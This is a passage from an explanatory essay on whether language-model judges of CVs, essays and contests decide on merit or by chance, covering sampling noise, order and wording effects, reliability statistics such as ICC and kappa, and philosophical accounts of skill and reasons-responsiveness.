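# Are Language Model Judgments Consistent Enough to Count as Decisions on Skill?

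## How a language model reaches a verdict

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. In the last few years, people have also used these programs to judge essays, job applications and the answers of other language models. Suppose a company has several hundred applicants for one job. For each applicant, the company's software gives the model the job description, the CV and an instruction to return a match score out of 100. Applicants who score 60 or more go on to a recruiter. One applicant scores 62. The software then sends the same CV to the same model with the same instruction, and this time the score is 58, which is too low for the applicant to go on to the recruiter.

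Those scores are made up, but this does happen in practice. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times each with two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, changing nothing between runs. They concluded that who makes a shortlist depends partly on the run.

Was either result, the 62 or the 58, a decision on the applicant's merit, meaning how good the CV is by the standard the company claims to apply? If the outcome depended mostly on which run counted, the process was closer to a lottery than a test. The difference can matter legally, because gambling law separates games of skill from games of chance, and an organiser who lets a model pick a prize winner may need to know which of the two the contest is. A rejected applicant may reasonably feel wronged by a bad run, and may also wonder what an appeal is worth if it only leads to another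 run.

A model judge is a language model asked to score, compare, accept or reject a submission. Engineers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. An entry is the submission being judged, and a call is one run of the model on one complete input.

### From text to verdict

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for model judges of computer code, compresses the whole procedure into one line:

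$$J \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(p \oplus r \oplus q)$$

Here $p$ is the task, $r$ is the entry or entries, $q$ is the instruction to judge, $J$ is the verdict, and $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. The model therefore receives the rules and the entries as one long string, with only some markers between the parts, and anything in that string can affect the verdict.

The instruction to the model is written in ordinary prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample that begins by addressing the model as an expert evaluator. It requires step-by-step reasoning, followed by a line with a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses an instruction that requires only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

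The model splits all this text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For every token in its vocabulary it then calculates a raw score for how well that token would come next. A formula turns the raw scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation starts again for the token after that. The random draw is what engineers call sampling. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, its probability is

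$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is.

Suppose a reply has got as far as the verdict, and only two tokens have any real chance of coming next: "shortlist", with a raw score of 2.0, and "reject", with 1.6. At temperature 1 the formula gives "shortlist" a probability of about 60%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings that down to 55%, near an even chance, and lowering it to 0.5 brings it up to 69%. So at temperature 1 the applicant gets through on six calls in ten, and two calls on the same CV disagree almost half the time. With raw scores of 6 and 1 instead, the applicant would get through on more than 99 calls in 100 at the same temperature. Sampling matters most, in other words, where the model's own preference is weak. (It is only the model's preference. Nothing so far guarantees that a strong one goes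 with a good CV.)

This example places all the randomness in the last token, which is roughly accurate for a judge that returns only a number but less accurate for one that writes out its reasoning first. That reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens, and each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate the next one. A reply that happens to start with the applicant's missing certificate can reach a quite different verdict from one that starts with the applicant's ten years of experience. The reasoning may make the verdict nearly certain by the time the model reaches it, but another call might produce different reasoning that makes the opposite verdict equally certain.

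Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, because the model then always picks the most likely token. Verdicts can still vary a little, probably because of small numerical differences in how cloud servers carry out the calculation. The setting is also not always available. The models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested let users choose the temperature only when reasoning is switched off, and use the default otherwise.

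The model's output is text, and a second, much simpler program has to find the verdict in it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, describes two ways of doing this. In the first, the instruction specifies a fixed sign, such as a letter between square brackets, and the program searches the reply for it. One model departed from the format often enough that Ayyagari switched to the second way, in which the provider's system restricts the verdict field to "A", "B" or "tie". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that some smaller models kept leaving out the curly braces that the format required, so the experimenters dropped that requirement. Somebody also has to choose what happens to an entry whose verdict the program cannot find. The software might run the call again, count the entry as a tie or throw it out, and the choice can change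 the result for the person who sent it.

Some automated judges reach a verdict without generating text, so they make no sequence of random draws. *CodeJudgeBench* describes models with an extra layer that developers train to output a single quality score. Ul Haq and colleagues compare ordinary language models with what they call decision models, which take the same input but directly return a probability for each of a few predefined answers.

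### Scores, choices and accept-or-reject decisions

People ask model judges for verdicts in several forms, and the form affects what can go wrong. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used six forms on one set of CVs: shortlist or reject, a suitability category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice of the stronger of two CVs, and a ranking of four. Most of what follows needs only three broad types: a score for one entry, a choice between two, and a decision to accept or reject.

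A model can score one entry at a time or choose between two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies how well models mark students' mathematics, connects scoring with rubric-based grading and feedback, where a mark has to mean something on its own, and choosing between two with collecting preferences. The advantage of scoring entries separately is that the order of presentation cannot matter. For this reason *J1* (2025), a paper on training model judges, calls such judges "inherently consistent", though their scores can still change from one call to the next.

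Choosing between two entries avoids the problem of defining what a 7 means. But one entry must come first in the text, and the order may bias the verdict. The instruction printed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tells the judge to "avoid any position biases", which shows that its designers expected some. A choice can also suggest a clearer difference between the entries than the evidence supports. The pairwise instruction in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows a tie only if the two responses are "truly indistinguishable", so the judge will normally still pick a winner when two entries are almost equal in quality.

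An organiser can use a language model to make an accept-or-reject decision in two ways. They can ask the model to answer "shortlist" or "reject", or they can collect scores from the model and apply a cut-off, in which case ordinary code makes the decision. The two methods can disagree. No natural point on a 100-point scale separates "reject" from "shortlist", so Roy and colleagues had to search for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist-or-reject answers.

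*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) gives a simple version of the second way, for job interviews. The model scores an answer from 1 to 4 on each of three criteria. An average of 3.0 or more means "advance", 1.5 or less means "do not advance", and anything in between means "defer" until further assessment. A candidate with three 3s advances. If one of those scores drops to 2, the average falls to 2.67 and the verdict becomes "defer". Because of this middle band, which many real procedures lack, a small change in score cannot move a candidate directly from "advance" to "do not advance".

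Another way to reach a verdict is to shortlist a fixed number of applicants. Ul Haq and colleagues had their models judge each CV on seven criteria, combined the answers into a weighted score out of 100, ranked the CVs for each job and looked at the top five. With this method, an applicant can drop off the shortlist because someone else's score rises, even if their own stays the same.

### Where such verdicts now count

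Using language models as judges is most established in the evaluation of language models themselves. According to Ayyagari, developers support many new releases and training methods with leaderboard scores assigned by a model judge. RAND, the American research organisation, has tested five methods of building automatic graders for open-ended tasks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools to sort and rank job applicants, though not all of these tools are language models.

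In education, language models now supplement older automated systems for scoring essays and short answers, according to the Center for Assessment (2026), an American testing organisation. Euronews (2025) reports an OECD survey in which 26% of the teachers who use AI said they use it to assess or mark student work. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) look back on a year of using AI judges at No More Marking, a company that assesses school writing by comparing pieces with each other.

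*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, generated AI reviews of its submissions alongside the human ones. Such a review can influence an acceptance decision without determining it.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association's international body, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases that rest on documents alone. The lawyer Dominic Sinnott explains that both sides must opt in and that the system drafts an award with a human still involved.

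Prize contests are the smallest of these uses so far, and the one to which the word "lottery" applies most literally. PetaPixel's *These Contest-Winning Photos Were Picked By AI, Not a Person* (2025) reports on a portrait competition, run by the maker of the photo software Excire, in which AI did all the judging and the winners shared $7,000. The judge was a system for rating photographs and quite possibly not a language model. According to Digital Camera World's *This photo contest celebrates portraits of real people*, the company advertised the judge as consistent and unbiased, a pitch that would suit either kind of system.

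### What can change while the entry stays the same

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a single judgment as a random mapping from the question, the responses, the wording of the instruction and the judge's settings to a verdict. The settings include the choice of model, the temperature and the order of the responses. Because the entry being judged is only one of these inputs, Roy and colleagues treat the whole configured system, including its prompts and screening rules, as what an employer has to test. Four of the other inputs matter most.

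- The call. Someone runs the identical input again and gets another verdict. This is call noise, and the applicant with 62 and then 58 ran into it.
- The order. Two entries allow two orders and four entries allow 24 (Roy and colleagues tried them all). If the verdict depends on which entry comes first, that is an order effect. Repeating the call will not expose it, since an organiser who always shows the entries in the same order can get the same answer every time and never learn that the reverse order would have given another.
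- The wording. A wording effect is a change of verdict after someone rephrases the instruction without changing what it asks. The condition is important, because some rewording does change what it asks. In *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*, a parent's experiment with essay marking, the strict version of the marking guide contains the line "a 4 should be unusual". An essay that loses marks under that guide has met a higher standard, and there is nothing erratic about that. If it lost marks because "assess" had become "evaluate", there would be.
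- The model version. Providers replace their models every few months, often under a name that stays the same or nearly so, and applicants on either side of an update may in effect have had different judges. Users can often ask for a fixed version, or snapshot, but only for as long as the provider keeps it running. Ayyagari had planned to compare two snapshots of Google's Gemini Pro, and the older one disappeared from the platform while the study was still under way.

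## What makes a decision responsive to skill

### Two conditions

To be responsive to skill, a judge must score consistently and also give better CVs higher scores. The applicant who scored 62 and then 58 would want consistency, but a judge that gives every CV a 60 is perfectly consistent without testing skill.

A skill-responsive decision is a decision whose outcome depends mainly on merit. It meets two conditions: the chance of success rises with merit, and changes irrelevant to merit seldom alter the outcome. More exactly, let $m$ be the merit of an entry, $x$ everything else that goes into the call (the order of the entries, the wording of the instruction, the applicant's name) and $c$ the random draws within the call. Let the verdict $V(m, x, c)$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The chance of success rises with merit if

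$$\Pr[V(m', x, c) = 1] \;\geq\; \Pr[V(m, x, c) = 1] \quad \text{whenever } m' > m$$

and the probability also climbs a good way between the weak entries and the strong ones. (The formula allows flat stretches, where slightly better entries do no better.) Irrelevant changes seldom matter if

$$\Pr[V(m, x, c) \neq V(m, x', c')]$$

is small, where $x'$ and $c'$ are another set of irrelevant circumstances and another call. "Mainly", "seldom" and "small" are matters of degree, and nothing in the mathematics says where to draw the line.

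Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the standard the decision is supposed to apply. A more formal tone should affect a verdict on tone, but not a verdict on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* and add that the size of an edit does not show whether it is relevant. Adding two words can make a sound claim go beyond its evidence, and it is possible to rewrite a whole paragraph without changing what is claimed.

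Their study measures seven model judges against a very similar pair of conditions. The researchers made harmless edits to some scientific claims, changing the format, the register or the order of the clauses. They edited others so that the claim overreached, for example by stretching a finding about one basin to all basins. Three people, who did not know which version had been edited, judged whether the edited version really claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers then set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

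The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models, and even the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after only 56% of the harmful edits. One overstated sentence is also a fairly small loss of merit, which a judge might take into account without its verdict crossing the cut-off. So the result does not show that these judges ignore overclaiming, but it does suggest that steady verdicts are poor evidence that a judge responds to changes in merit. Llama 4 Scout, for example, kept its verdict after 98% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 9% of the harmful ones.

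Chen and colleagues also prove that neither figure limits the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores perfectly on harmless edits and zero on the rest, a judge that changes its verdict after every edit does the reverse, and suitable randomising gives every combination in between. Their formula counts any change of verdict as sensitivity, even when the judge rates the overclaim higher, so the definition above requires success to rise with merit, not just vary with it.

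### Four imaginary judges

A judge can give the same verdict on an essay every time without responding to skill. Suppose an essay contest runs each entry through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. Essays with even numbers go through. A thousand runs on one essay give the same verdict, so the flip rate, the share of repeated calls that depart from the most common verdict, is zero. There is also no order effect or wording effect. Yet a brilliant essay has the same 50% chance as a shopping list, and deleting a comma reverses the verdict half the time. Setting a language model's temperature to zero similarly makes its verdicts repeat more often, whatever they are based on.

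The length judge, which always picks the longer entry, is just as repeatable but harder to dismiss, because longer entries are sometimes better. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed a set of short science answers, each with a checklist of ten possible points. The number of sentences in an answer had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of points it contained. On a pool like that, the length judge would choose the better of two answers about seven times in ten. Better answers would win more often, but only because they tended to be longer. Padding a poor answer or cutting filler from a good one would make the poor one win. The definition therefore holds everything else fixed while merit changes.

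Another judge might be noisy but right on average, scoring each entry at its true merit plus a random error, typically about 5 points on a 100-point scale. An entry that is 10 points better than another would win on 92% of calls, but one that is only 1 point better would win on 56%. The same judge's decision mostly follows merit in the first case and is close to a coin toss in the second. Averaging 25 calls for each entry raises the 56% to 76%, whereas no number of repeated calls would help with the length judge.

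The lot-drawing judge scores 400 essays with perfect accuracy, finds that the top four are within two points of each other, and draws lots among them. A second draw would pick a different winner three times out of four, so this judge does far worse than the code judge on a test of repeatability. But the other 396 entrants lost because their essays were weaker, and none of them could have won by luck. The choice of the top four is therefore entirely responsive to skill, while the choice of a winner among them is pure chance.

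Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be high even when a judge ignores skill. If only 5 applicants in 100 deserve a place, a judge that rejects everybody is right 95% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the pass mark, even when the judge and the marks stay the same. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark the science answers and compared 180 of its results with the true marks. With a pass mark of four points out of ten, 96% of the pass-or-fail verdicts were correct, compared with 90% for a pass mark of six.

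The absence of group bias also doesn't make a decision responsive to skill, since a fair lottery treats every group alike. Conversely, decisions can be discriminatory even if they depend mainly on merit. For example, a judge might follow merit closely but deduct two points from every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, which is irrelevant to merit. The deduction changes the outcome only for applicants within two points of the cut-off, so the decisions may still depend *mainly* on merit.

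### Writing to the judge's taste

Entrants who find out that the judge goes by length can learn to write long essays, and some will be better at it than others. The result then depends on a skill other than the one the contest advertised.

A more realistic case is a model judge that gives higher scores to CVs with a confident tone and phrases copied from the job advertisement. An applicant with access to the same model can test fifty drafts and send the one that scores highest. The company wanted good accountants but has partly selected for skill at writing for its software. The effect of that skill on the outcome isn't luck, but by the definition used here it isn't responsiveness to merit either, because the company never claimed to be selecting for it. Knowing whether some skill decides a contest may be enough to tell if it is a game of chance, but a rejected accountant will also care which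 skill it was.

Whether a decision is responsive to skill can depend on what the organiser announces. If an organiser openly runs a contest to write the text that a given model scores highest, then the stated merit is the ability to write such text, and a decision that follows the model's scores is responsive to skill. A similar announcement would not make the code judge's decisions responsive to skill, because nobody can guess which texts come out even. An entrant with a copy of the program could keep moving commas until the result was even, but this takes two attempts on average and requires hardly any skill.

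### Merit, presentation and call noise

A simple model separates these influences. Write the score of an entry on one call as

$$s = m + p + e$$

where $m$ is merit, $p$ is presentation and $e$ is call noise. Presentation here means anything other than merit that shifts an entry's score by the same amount on every call, such as its length, its tone or a fixed place in the running order. Call noise is different each time. If the three are independent, their variances (the usual measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean) add up to the variance of the scores:

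$$\sigma_s^2 = \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Suppose that in the scores of one judge, the "variable judge", merit has a variance of 1, and presentation and call noise have 0.25 each, for a total of 1.5. A rerun changes only the noise, so it reproduces 1.25 out of 1.5, or 83% of the variance. Merit accounts for 1 out of 1.5, or 67%.

Suppose a second, steady judge has no noise, perhaps because every setting is fixed, and presentation has a variance of 0.5. A rerun then reproduces 100% of the variance in its scores, and merit still accounts for 67%. If the scores follow a bell curve, both judges rank the better of two random entries first about 80% of the time. Rerunning the judges would reveal no flaw in the steady one, even though it ranks about 20% of such pairs incorrectly.

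| Judge and pool | Merit | Presentation | Call noise | Rerun reproduces | Merit supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable judge, all entrants | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 83% | 67% |
| Steady judge, all entrants | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Variable judge, close finalists | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 58% | 17% |
| Code judge | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Merit's share is the product of two others:

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_s^2} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2} \times \frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

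The first fraction on the right is validity, or how far the stable part of the scores follows merit. The second is repeatability. The variable judge has 80% validity and 83% repeatability, and the steady judge has 67% and 100%. An organiser can raise the variable judge's merit share towards 80% by averaging many calls, but the steady judge's share stays at 67% regardless of the number of calls.

In the row for close finalists, the same variable judge assesses entries that hardly differ in merit. The share due to merit falls from 67% to 17%, although the judge is no worse. Responsiveness to skill is therefore a property of a decision by a particular judge about a particular pool, and a supplier cannot guarantee it for the judge alone.

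### Two common statistics

The 83% has a name, the intraclass correlation, often shortened to ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between entries rather than differences between repeated calls on the same entry. It also equals the correlation between the scores from two calls. Merit and presentation enter it only as a sum, so repeated scores alone cannot separate them.

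Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models score each answer in a set 50 times and found an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both models, 55.3% of the variance lay between questions, which the paper attributes to "genuine quality differences". Some of it may well reflect quality, but if a judge gives an answer an extra half point on every call for its neat bullet points, that also contributes to the 55.3%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly interprets a value of 0.7 on a related coefficient as 70% "true quality differences" and 30% measurement error.

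The ICC also depends on the pool of answers. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar, high quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. That probably lowered the coefficients, because noise accounts for more of the variation in scores when the answers differ little in merit. So an ICC of 0.58 could understate how repeatable the same model's scores would be on an ordinary mixed pool, and still overstate how much those scores depend on merit.

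Zhu demonstrates both problems with a coefficient called KR-20, which rises when answers that pass one line of a checklist tend to pass the others. It was 0.5223 when calculated from Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 when calculated from the correct verdicts, so using it to grade the judge would give Haiku almost the same grade as a judge that made no mistakes. When Zhu ran simulations with the judge's error rate held at Haiku's 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68.

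The near-match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly a coincidence. When Zhu scattered errors at random, at Haiku's measured rates, the coefficient fell to 0.47 on average. Haiku's real errors came in clusters, several in the same answer or on the same question, and this raised the coefficient back to 0.52, which shows that errors a judge repeats can look like consistency. Zhu advises that any question about the judge itself needs either correct answers to compare with or some variation in the judge, such as several wordings of the instruction.

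The ICC is for scores. For verdicts such as "shortlist" and "reject", the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the variable judge, with bell-curve scores and a cut-off that admits half the entries, two calls agree on 81% of entries. Unrelated calls would agree on 50%, so kappa is 0.63. If the cut-off admits only the top tenth, agreement rises to 92%, but kappa drops to about 0.56, because unrelated calls that both reject nearly every entry would agree on 82%. A second call rejects four in ten of the entries that the first admits.

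Kappa can also compare two different judges. Yagubyan's two models preferred the same answer, by majority over their 50 calls, on 22 of 29 questions. This 76% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.51. Even a high kappa between judges would not show whether they agree on merit or have similar tastes. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three language models with three human examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Pairs of models averaged 0.71 on a version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement, about one and a half times the average for pairs of humans.

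The gap in agreement between the humans and the models came mostly from three answers on a point that the regulations did not settle. Without those three, the two groups were nearly level on another coefficient of agreement, at 0.73 for the humans and 0.79 for the models. On such a point, three experienced lawyers may have good reason to disagree, and three models may agree because they learned from similar text, so the gap is weak evidence that the models are the better examiners.

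### Success because of competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's work on why knowing something is better than being right by luck also offers an answer to an organiser who cares only that the best entry wins. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) uses the example of an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because* of the skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it is not apt.

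A verdict can also be right by luck. Suppose a model judge is generally competent but scores plain writing three points too low, and the best essay in a contest is plainly written. On the call that decides the contest, call noise happens to add three points, and the essay wins. The result is right, but the judge's competence does not explain why, and the same essay might have lost on another call. A list of correct past winners cannot reveal this because it records only the results.

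Sosa's account suits language model judges because it does not require a performer to have intentions. In his view, a thermostat, a heart or a bridge can perform well or badly, even though it would be a stretch to call a puppet an agent. So we can ask whether a verdict was right because of the judge's competence without first settling whether a language model has aims of its own. The two gusts are a clear case, but most contest results come from both competence and luck. Sosa's account is less helpful than the variance model for estimating how much each contributed.

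In a contest, the entrant tries to produce a good entry and the judge tries to identify one. If the code judge happens to pass a brilliant essay, the entrant has shown skill and succeeded, but not because of that skill. If an excellent judge gives first prize to a copied essay, the verdict on the text may be apt, but the entrant didn't win by writing well. An entrant wins *because of* skill only if the entry is the product of that skill and the judge's competence makes the result reflect the difference in quality. Showing only that the entrants were skilled, or only that the judge is a powerful model, therefore doesn't fully answer the charge that a contest was a lottery.

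Sosa adds a second level of skill, knowing when not to shoot. An archer in a competition has to shoot when the turn comes, but a hunter can let a risky target go, and Sosa argues that the hunter's choice of shot can itself be competent or incompetent. Sosa told Marshall, in *the virtue epistemologist*, that the fuller aim is to make an attempt if and only if it would be apt. A quiz contestant who guesses correctly has aimed at the truth and hit it, but only by guessing. A model judge that must name a winner is in the competition archer's position, and its verdict on two nearly equal entries may be little more than a guess. Allowing "tie" or "defer" puts it in the hunter's position. Deferring in the right cases is a separate competence, which an organiser would also have to test.

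### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue, roughly, that a person has the control needed for moral responsibility when their action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They consider strong responsiveness, which means following every sufficient reason, too strict a requirement and weak responsiveness too lax, so they settle on a moderate kind. They also distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it, which means choosing in accordance with it.

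Weak responsiveness is too easy to satisfy, because a single possible case is enough. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets the weak requirement because there is a reason for which he would have refrained from stealing, though intuitively this does not make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) illustrates it with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. Fischer and Ravizza rule this out by requiring that the cases in which a person recognises reasons form an understandable pattern.

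This suggests that a model judge needs a stricter test than most demonstrations provide. Showing that a judge marks down one terrible essay establishes only the weak kind of responsiveness. Testers also have to vary the merit in steps, keeping the model and the instruction fixed, and check that the verdicts form a sensible pattern. If the judge takes marks off an essay for five factual errors but restores them at six, something has gone wrong, even if the five-error verdict looked fine by itself.

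The distinction between recognising a reason and reacting to it also applies to contests, but there reacting matters more. For moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza require regular recognition of reasons but only a weak capacity to react to them, because they hold that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. A contest requires regular reaction. A model may write in its reasoning that a CV lacks the required certificate and still give it 85. The reasoning shows something like recognition, but the other applicants are affected by the score.

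Todd and Tognazzini object to Fischer and Ravizza's whole account, and their objection applies more directly to model judges than to most people. In their example, Tony can see that causing pain is a reason not to slap anybody, except in your case. His responses to reasons form a mostly regular pattern, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfection, so Tony counts as responsible for slapping you even though he could not recognise the one reason that mattered. Todd and Tognazzini also consider a version in which Tony is blind to a whole type of reason, such as everything to do with pain. This answers the possible reply that nobody is blind in so arbitrary a way, and the same problem arises.

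Model judges seem to miss some types of flaw more often than others. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, roughly from "some" to "all", but after only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Human readers recognised both as overclaiming. Neither an average over all the edits nor the share of variance due to merit would show this difference.

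As one possible repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the process work properly in general and also be able to recognise the reason actually present in the case. A rejected applicant could ask for the same. If the main strength of a CV is ten years of managing a family farm, the applicant needs to know whether the judge credits that kind of experience, and they cannot learn this from a merit share of 67% across the whole pool.

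## Different verdicts on identical input

Call noise is easy to measure. A tester sends the same input to the same model many times and counts the verdicts, without needing to know the correct answer. Several researchers have done this since 2025, and all found some noise. The amount depends heavily on the model, the task and how close the entries are.

### Why temperature zero does not remove it

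At ordinary temperatures the main cause is sampling. At temperature zero there is no random draw, but the output often still varies because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and doing them in a different order can change the last few digits of the raw scores.

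The order changes mainly because the load on the servers changes, according to the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the server divides up the arithmetic. An applicant's score can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines has published code to fix this, but only the servers' operator can install it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) suggests that routing may also contribute, because two calls to one model may go to different machines whose hardware rounds slightly differently. The paper adds that outsiders cannot know for sure because the models are proprietary.

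Such small shifts can change the choice between two tokens only when their scores are almost equal. If "shortlist" has a raw score of 2.0 and "reject" has 1.6, rounding will not reverse them. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models that judge which of two replies is safer, found that some votes changed between runs at temperature zero. It interprets a changed vote as a sign that the judge gave the two options similar raw scores, and suggests that this may not be a fault, since the replies may be about equally safe. That is a fair point about a judge that answers immediately, but it is weaker for one that reasons first, because rounding can change an early word in the reasoning and lead to a confident opposite verdict.

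With some recent models, users cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out and warns that some values produce an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove it unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Luna allows but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A contest organiser who has promised "temperature zero" in published rules may have to break that promise or stay with an older or smaller model.

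### Fifty calls on the same pair

Yagubyan, whose repeated scores produced the ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77, also had the same two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers to each of 29 tasks, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The tasks covered ten categories, such as coding, ethics and writing. The judges compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could pick either answer or call a tie.

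The flip rate averaged 13.3% for the first judge and 13.9% for the second, or 13.6% overall, but few tasks were near that average. The medians were 4% and 6%, so on a typical task two or three calls in 50 differed from the most common verdict. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 tasks (28%), and their worst tasks reached 46% and 56%. One call was therefore about as good as 50 on most tasks, but on a sizeable minority it was a weak predictor of the next call's verdict.

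When the flip rate is 14%, the chance that a rerun changes the result is higher than 14%, though Yagubyan treats the two as the same. The flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict, whereas a rerun changes the result when two calls differ from each other, and either call may be the one that departs from the most common verdict. If 14% of calls on a pair go to the less common of two verdicts, two calls disagree $2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$, or 24%, of the time.

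A flip rate can exceed 50% here because a tie counts as a third outcome, so the most common verdict can get less than half the calls. On the task with a 56% flip rate, it got 22 calls out of 50, and the other two verdicts shared the remaining 28. With three outcomes, a judge that picked at random would have a flip rate of up to 67%, so this task was close to random but not "worse than a fair 50/50 split", which is how the paper describes it.

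The 13.6% is probably higher than an organiser would see with ordinary entries and a fixed procedure. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between calls. The input was therefore not strictly identical, and the figure mixes order effects with call noise. A judge with no call noise that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate close to 50% on this test.

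The shuffling also makes the results at temperature zero harder to interpret. Yagubyan ran ten calls per pair at that setting, and the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. If the order varied in this run too, as it did in the main experiment, it may have caused some of them. One task had a flip rate of exactly 50%, which looks a lot like an order effect.

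The scores are a cleaner measure of random variation between calls because the judges scored each answer separately, so the order of the answers could not affect the result. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, which gives a single score a margin of roughly 1.2 points either way. If one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 from a single call each, that is weak evidence that the answers differ in quality.

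### Other judges and other tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, kept the prompt and settings fixed and did not select entries for closeness. They ran three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) three times each on three tasks. The models labelled a summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article, rated summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and fluency, and chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

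They measured how far each judge agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between runs and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers interpret the scale as they do kappa's, and commonly treat 0.8 as good.

| Judge | Consistent or inconsistent | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
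| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

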